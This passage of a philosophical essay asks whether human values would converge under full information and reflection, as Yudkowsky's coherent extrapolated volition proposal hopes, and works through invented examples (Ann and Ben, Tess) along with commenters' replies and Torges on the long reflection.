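In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky imagines that if Fred's hatred were reduced, Fred would be horrified by his plan. He concludes that killing Steve isn't part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

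This changes Fred's state, and the justification is that Fred himself wants the change. Yudkowsky therefore has a better answer than most to why a calm person's values should count for more than an angry person's. But the sort of person Fred wishes to be may also depend on his state. After a fight with Steve, he might wish he were less forgiving. Yudkowsky acknowledges that taking such wishes into account can make the result either more or less predictable.

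The wish to be better can also lead to strange values. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines a man who wants to be more altruistic and whose concern expands in steps until it covers even lifeless objects. Some readers took this to mean that at least one step was a mistake. Another compared the man's objection to the final result with that of an eighteenth-century man who rejects rights for black people because women might be next. On this view, someone who hasn't followed the reasoning can't reject its conclusion just because it looks absurd to him. That is a fair point about arguments, but it is less convincing if some of the steps were changes of feeling, because then there may be no reasoning for him to follow.

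Growing up together is another way to make people's states more alike. Yudkowsky includes it partly because people do influence one another, and partly because he wants the result to reflect the social forces that make people nicer. People who had grown up together would have learned from each other, but they would also have had similar childhoods and fears. If they agreed, we couldn't tell how much of their agreement came from what they had learned.

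Yudkowsky's proposal also gives a wish more weight if people have stronger emotions about it or a more settled philosophy behind it. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. So if fear makes some people want protection more intensely, it also gives their wish more influence.

### Ann and Ben

An invented example shows how information can push people apart. Ann and Ben live in the same country and each give some weight to equality when they think about its laws. Each person's weight is

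r + 0.4s

Here r is the part that depends on what the person knows, and s is how insecure the person's life is, from 0 to 1. Ann is poor and may lose her job, so her s is 1. She knows little about inequality, and her r is 0.2. Ben is completely secure, so his s is 0. He overestimates the harm inequality does, and his r is 0.7. Full information would bring everyone's r to 0.5.

| | Ann | Ben | Gap |
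|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Full information, circumstances unchanged | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Full information, both secure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full information, both insecure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Ann and Ben nearly agreed at the start because her ignorance roughly cancelled the effect of her insecurity, while his false beliefs made up for his lack of insecurity. Once they both know everything, nothing offsets the effect of their circumstances, and the gap between their values is four times as large. An observer might wrongly conclude that one of them has failed to learn something.

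Information brings Ann and Ben into agreement if they are equally secure. If Ann had been secure from the beginning, her weight would have been 0.2 and Ben's 0.7, and learning would have closed the whole gap. So researchers who gave facts only to people in similar circumstances might find steady convergence and might wrongly expect the same of everyone.

Ann and Ben can agree completely on a weight of 0.5 for equality or on 0.9, depending on which condition they share. If equality has a correct weight that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, at least one of these agreements is mistaken, even though everyone involved has full information and reasons perfectly. And if secure people would settle on 0.5 whatever the correct weight was, their agreement is no evidence that 0.5 is correct. Similarly, two witnesses in yellow glasses may agree that a white car was yellow, and adding more witnesses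 in the same glasses wouldn't make the agreement better evidence of the car's color.

If the correct weight does depend on people's attitudes, neither agreement is mistaken, but we have to choose between them. More information can't help us choose because Ann and Ben already have all of it, including the fact that they would agree on 0.5 if both were secure and on 0.9 if neither was.

In the formula, insecurity matters as much to a fully informed person as to anyone else, but nobody knows whether that is true. If the 0.4 shrank to zero as people learned more, Ann and Ben would both end at 0.5 whatever their circumstances. The example shows only that whether people agree after learning isn't enough to establish whether their values depend only on information.

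### The mood in which someone hears an argument

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Meaning of Right* contains a possible answer to the whole objection. He imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He says killing would still be wrong, because he uses "right" to mean meeting a particular standard, which includes things like survival, happiness and people's control over their own lives. The pill would change what he wanted without changing that standard.

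If this is correct, a change in mood or wealth can't change what is right. But the standard includes the moral arguments that would sway Yudkowsky if he heard them, as well as what he cares about now. His present values therefore only approximate the ones he would have after hearing every argument, so far as those are definite.

A reader named Marcello replied that there might not be one. He suggested that the order in which someone heard the arguments, and their mood at the time, could influence which arguments they came to trust. Even a cup of coffee might change how a person's inner conflicts turned out. If so, a mood could have an effect similar to the pill's, but earlier, by helping to determine the standard itself.

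Suppose Tess's concern for strangers is 5 out of 10. One argument supports raising it to 8 and another supports lowering it to 2. She adopts an argument's conclusion if it is within 3 points of her current view, and otherwise she distrusts the argument and keeps her view. If she hears the argument for 8 first, she moves to 8 and stays there, because the other argument's conclusion is now 6 points away. If she hears the argument for 2 first, she moves to 2 and stays there for the same reason.

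Suppose Tess is in a good mood, which raises her concern to 6 for the afternoon. The argument for 2 is now too far from her view, so she ends at 8 whichever order she hears the two arguments in. In a bad mood she would start at 4 and end at 2. When the mood passes, she may slip back by a point, to 7 or 3, but the argument she rejected is still more than 3 points away. Hearing the same arguments in different moods has turned a 2-point difference that would have lasted an afternoon into a lasting difference of 4 points.

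Real people aren't this rigid, and the experiments on philosophers gave only weak evidence that order affects general principles. But those experiments didn't test what happens after someone has heard thousands of arguments, each of which might affect how they respond to the next.

A reader commenting on Armstrong pointed out that no human brain can hold all the knowledge in the universe, so a powerful AI that extrapolated someone's values would also have to choose what to tell them and in what order. Hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, for example, might make them care more.

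### Replies to Marcello

Yudkowsky replied to Marcello that an AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This is consistent with his original proposal, in which an AI that finds the results too chaotic leaves the problem open, asks a programmer or shuts down safely.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why we should expect any agreement. He suggested that a very clever persuader might convince one person of a certain morality, get him to stop listening to other arguments, and then do the same to someone else with a different morality. Yudkowsky asked whether he really thought that people could end up anywhere, with no clusters among the possible end points. Dai thought so, but said it was also possible that clusters would exist and be morally irrelevant. He reasoned that human minds didn't develop in order to hear every possible moral argument, so the moralities they ended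 up with might be accidental, and perhaps horrifying to us now.

Armstrong argues that if very many starting points lead to only a few end points, the procedure may be determining the result more than people's original values are. One reader replied that this might instead mean that morality is objective. Another saw nothing wrong with having few end points, since many searches for a best answer can start almost anywhere and still have only a few acceptable results.

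We could partly test these explanations by comparing three procedures, in which people get arguments before stories, get stories before arguments, or choose the order themselves. The order is probably responsible for the end points if they differ between procedures, and probably isn't if people reach the same few each time. But agreement across all three would still not show that the end points were correct, because everyone might have been in the same mood or equally secure throughout.

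More than ten years after the original exchange, a commenter called orthonormal offered a different defence, accepting that slightly different versions of the procedure might lead to quite different futures. Their example was a thousand copies of one thoughtful person living together comfortably and discussing what an AI should do until a large majority agreed on a plan. Orthonormal would be fairly happy with a future chosen at random from the results of such procedures, since many futures can be acceptable even if some are not.

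This is plausible, and it may be enough for someone deciding what to build. But accepting it means giving up the claim that reflection leads to one set of values. It also relies on our present judgement that the procedures are good. The thousand copies, for instance, would live in comfort, and might settle on a different plan if they were afraid of losing their homes.

A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* offers a similar defence. The commenter imagines designing a paradise for dogs, and thinks there are probably infinitely many stable futures that humans would willingly choose and be content with. Another commenter warns against assuming that people would willingly choose whatever they wouldn't complain about afterwards. The same warning applies to Claire's colleagues, who didn't complain about having got used to the tents.

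### How long reflection would take

The philosopher Will MacAskill has suggested that humanity might set aside a long period to work out what is valuable. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, describes how estimates of its length have shrunk. In 2018, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another podcast that year he mentioned a million years. But according to a 2026 description of "viatopia", a newer proposal that also includes a period of reflection, the process might not need to last very long if superintelligent AI did enough of the thinking. Torges has the impression that people in the field now take seriously the idea that weeks or months could be enough.

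Torges thinks the shorter estimates combine two processes. One is learning, which gives people more accurate beliefs. AI could speed this up enormously by producing evidence and arguments, although people would still need time to understand them unless they deferred to the AI. The other, which he calls becoming, is changing what you value and how you decide, and he argues that AI can't do this for anyone.

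Suppose an AI simulates a wiser version of Torges and reports that, if he reflected for longer, he would give up his desire for revenge. Torges points out that he still wants revenge after hearing the report. He could learn what he would want after reflecting without having done the reflection himself. The AI would also have to choose how to simulate his reflection, and different methods might give different answers.

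He considers whether a prediction of his actual choice would help more. The prediction has to remain true after he hears it. If he would have made the same choice anyway, hearing it hasn't helped him decide, and if he makes the choice because he heard it, he hasn't decided for himself. A prediction that came with good reasons could save him some time, but Torges could count that as help with learning.

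Torges adds that the problem remains even if there are moral facts for AI to discover. Someone who hears that a moral claim is true may not be motivated to act on it, and may find it alien or abhorrent. AI might help people understand such facts sooner, but people would still have to care about them.

His distinction is close to the one between information and state. An AI could tell Ann that she would give equality a weight of 0.5 if she were secure. With full information she already knows this, and her weight is still 0.9. If hearing it were enough to move her to 0.5, her values would depend on information after all.

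But Torges also says that values change on the timescale of a human life, and some influences on a person's state work much faster. If an AI gave Ann a secure income, or a drug that removed her fear, the weight she gives a value might fall within a month or an hour. Torges could answer that she hadn't reflected and that the AI had merely altered her. That seems right about the drug but is less clear about the income, since people who hope that prosperity will make everyone wiser are hoping for something very similar. So AI could probably speed up changes in values, but perhaps not the kind that people would recognise as their own.

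The length of a reflection also affects which states people are in. If it lasts a few weeks, Ann will probably still be insecure at the end and Ben will still be secure, so they may finish further apart than they started. If it lasts 10,000 years, and people live about as long as they do now, nobody will live through all of it. The people who finally agree will have grown up in conditions that earlier generations chose. If they all grew up secure, they might agree on 0.5 for that reason, and have little idea what it was like to hold 0.9.

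### Varying people's circumstances

Defenders of convergence could deliberately vary the states people are in and trust only the values that persist. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief and a computer scientist who wants to prove a conjecture could be the same person in different circumstances, so there is nothing that the person "really" wants. Defenders could start from a reply to the post, which says that values can depend on many conditions without being chaotic, because there is still a fact about how they depend on them. This makes the problem harder, because we have to consider every case instead of just one.

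That is true of Ann and Ben. The formula r + 0.4s is definite, both of them could know it, and it settles some questions. If a law is worth passing whenever equality has a weight of at least 0.4, they will both support it however secure they are. But if the law is worth passing only at a weight of 0.7 or more, a secure person will oppose it and an insecure person will support it. They have to live under the same law, so it doesn't help to say that each answer is right for someone in a certain condition.

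A more ambitious version would have people live in both conditions. Suppose Ann spends five years in security while Ben spends five years without it. If she then gives equality 0.5 and he gives it 0.9, they have only swapped views. But if both give it 0.7, and still do when their circumstances change again, each has kept something from the earlier condition that doesn't depend on being in it. That would be good evidence for the information-only premise, because what they kept could be knowledge of what each condition is like.

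This reply works only if people can carry the lessons of one state into another. They would also have to agree on which states to try and whether to leave some out, such as severe depression.

### Whether the effects are small or temporary

Defenders can also point out that many influences seem to have little effect. Bitter drinks hardly changed people's moral judgements, and Swedish lottery winners' moral views showed no sign of change. If the effect of insecurity were 0.04 instead of 0.4, Ann and Ben would end up at 0.54 and 0.5, and calling that a disagreement might seem pedantic.

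The experiments and lottery studies support this reply for brief moods and for money received in adulthood. They provide much less evidence about upbringing or decades of a certain kind of work, which may have larger effects. The reply holds only if the combined effect of all such influences is small, including those researchers can't assign at random.

Small differences in values can also have large consequences. Suppose a government has 100 units to divide between equality and economic growth. Ann gives equality a weight of 0.52 and growth 0.48, while Ben does the reverse. If each unit spent on an aim achieves as much as the one before, Ann will want to spend all 100 on equality and Ben all 100 on growth. If each unit achieves less than the one before, with logarithmic returns, Ann will want to spend 52 on equality and Ben will want to spend 48 on it. So whether a small difference in values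 matters depends on the decision people are making.

A temporary mood does no harm if the person later reconsiders everything she decided while in it. Tess didn't, because by the time her mood passed she no longer trusted the argument she had rejected. The defenders need people to be more open-minded than Tess, so that an argument that failed to persuade them in a bad mood can still persuade them later. Many people seem to be that open-minded, and researchers could test this by presenting the same arguments to people in different moods and repeating them a month later.

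### Whether partial agreement is enough

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require people to agree about everything. In *The Meaning of Right* he denies that any moral argument could persuade every possible mind, but he thinks humans are psychologically similar enough to give "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence". He says that if three people find a pie, all of them are bound to think of giving each person a third. He allows that two people's views might or might not become much closer if they learned all the facts and thought for a million years.

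The pie example shows how people can share an idea without giving it the same importance. Ann and Ben would both think of equal shares, but they differ in how much they would give up to get them, which is usually what arguments about inequality are about.

Others have stated the hope more strongly. According to *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, some AI safety researchers often say that if they do the job properly, it shouldn't matter who does it, because the result should be "path-independent", meaning that people would reach it from any starting point. A critic called this claim literally false in the discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*. A defender answered that nobody had claimed people would agree about vanilla and chocolate, and that in a universe with so many resources, people could live different sorts of lives.

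Letting people live by their own values works well for tastes in ice cream, and fairly well for the choice between a devout life and a secular one. It doesn't work for values that concern how other people live. If Ben's community lets some of its members go hungry, Ann will object even if her own community doesn't. For partial agreement to be enough in such cases, people would have to agree about which differences to tolerate, and their circumstances could affect that too.

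Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He imagines that people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. This might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes. Similarly, Ann and Ben might agree to rule out famine and slavery even if they never agreed on a tax rate.

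This is probably the most promising of the replies, because it requires so little. But it assumes that holding back is neutral when people disagree. One commenter on *The Meaning of Right* asked whether an AI that controlled everything could be said not to act. The same problem arises without AI. If Ann and Ben leave the law as it is because they can't agree on how much weight to give equality, Ann might still lose her job, while Ben keeps his security.
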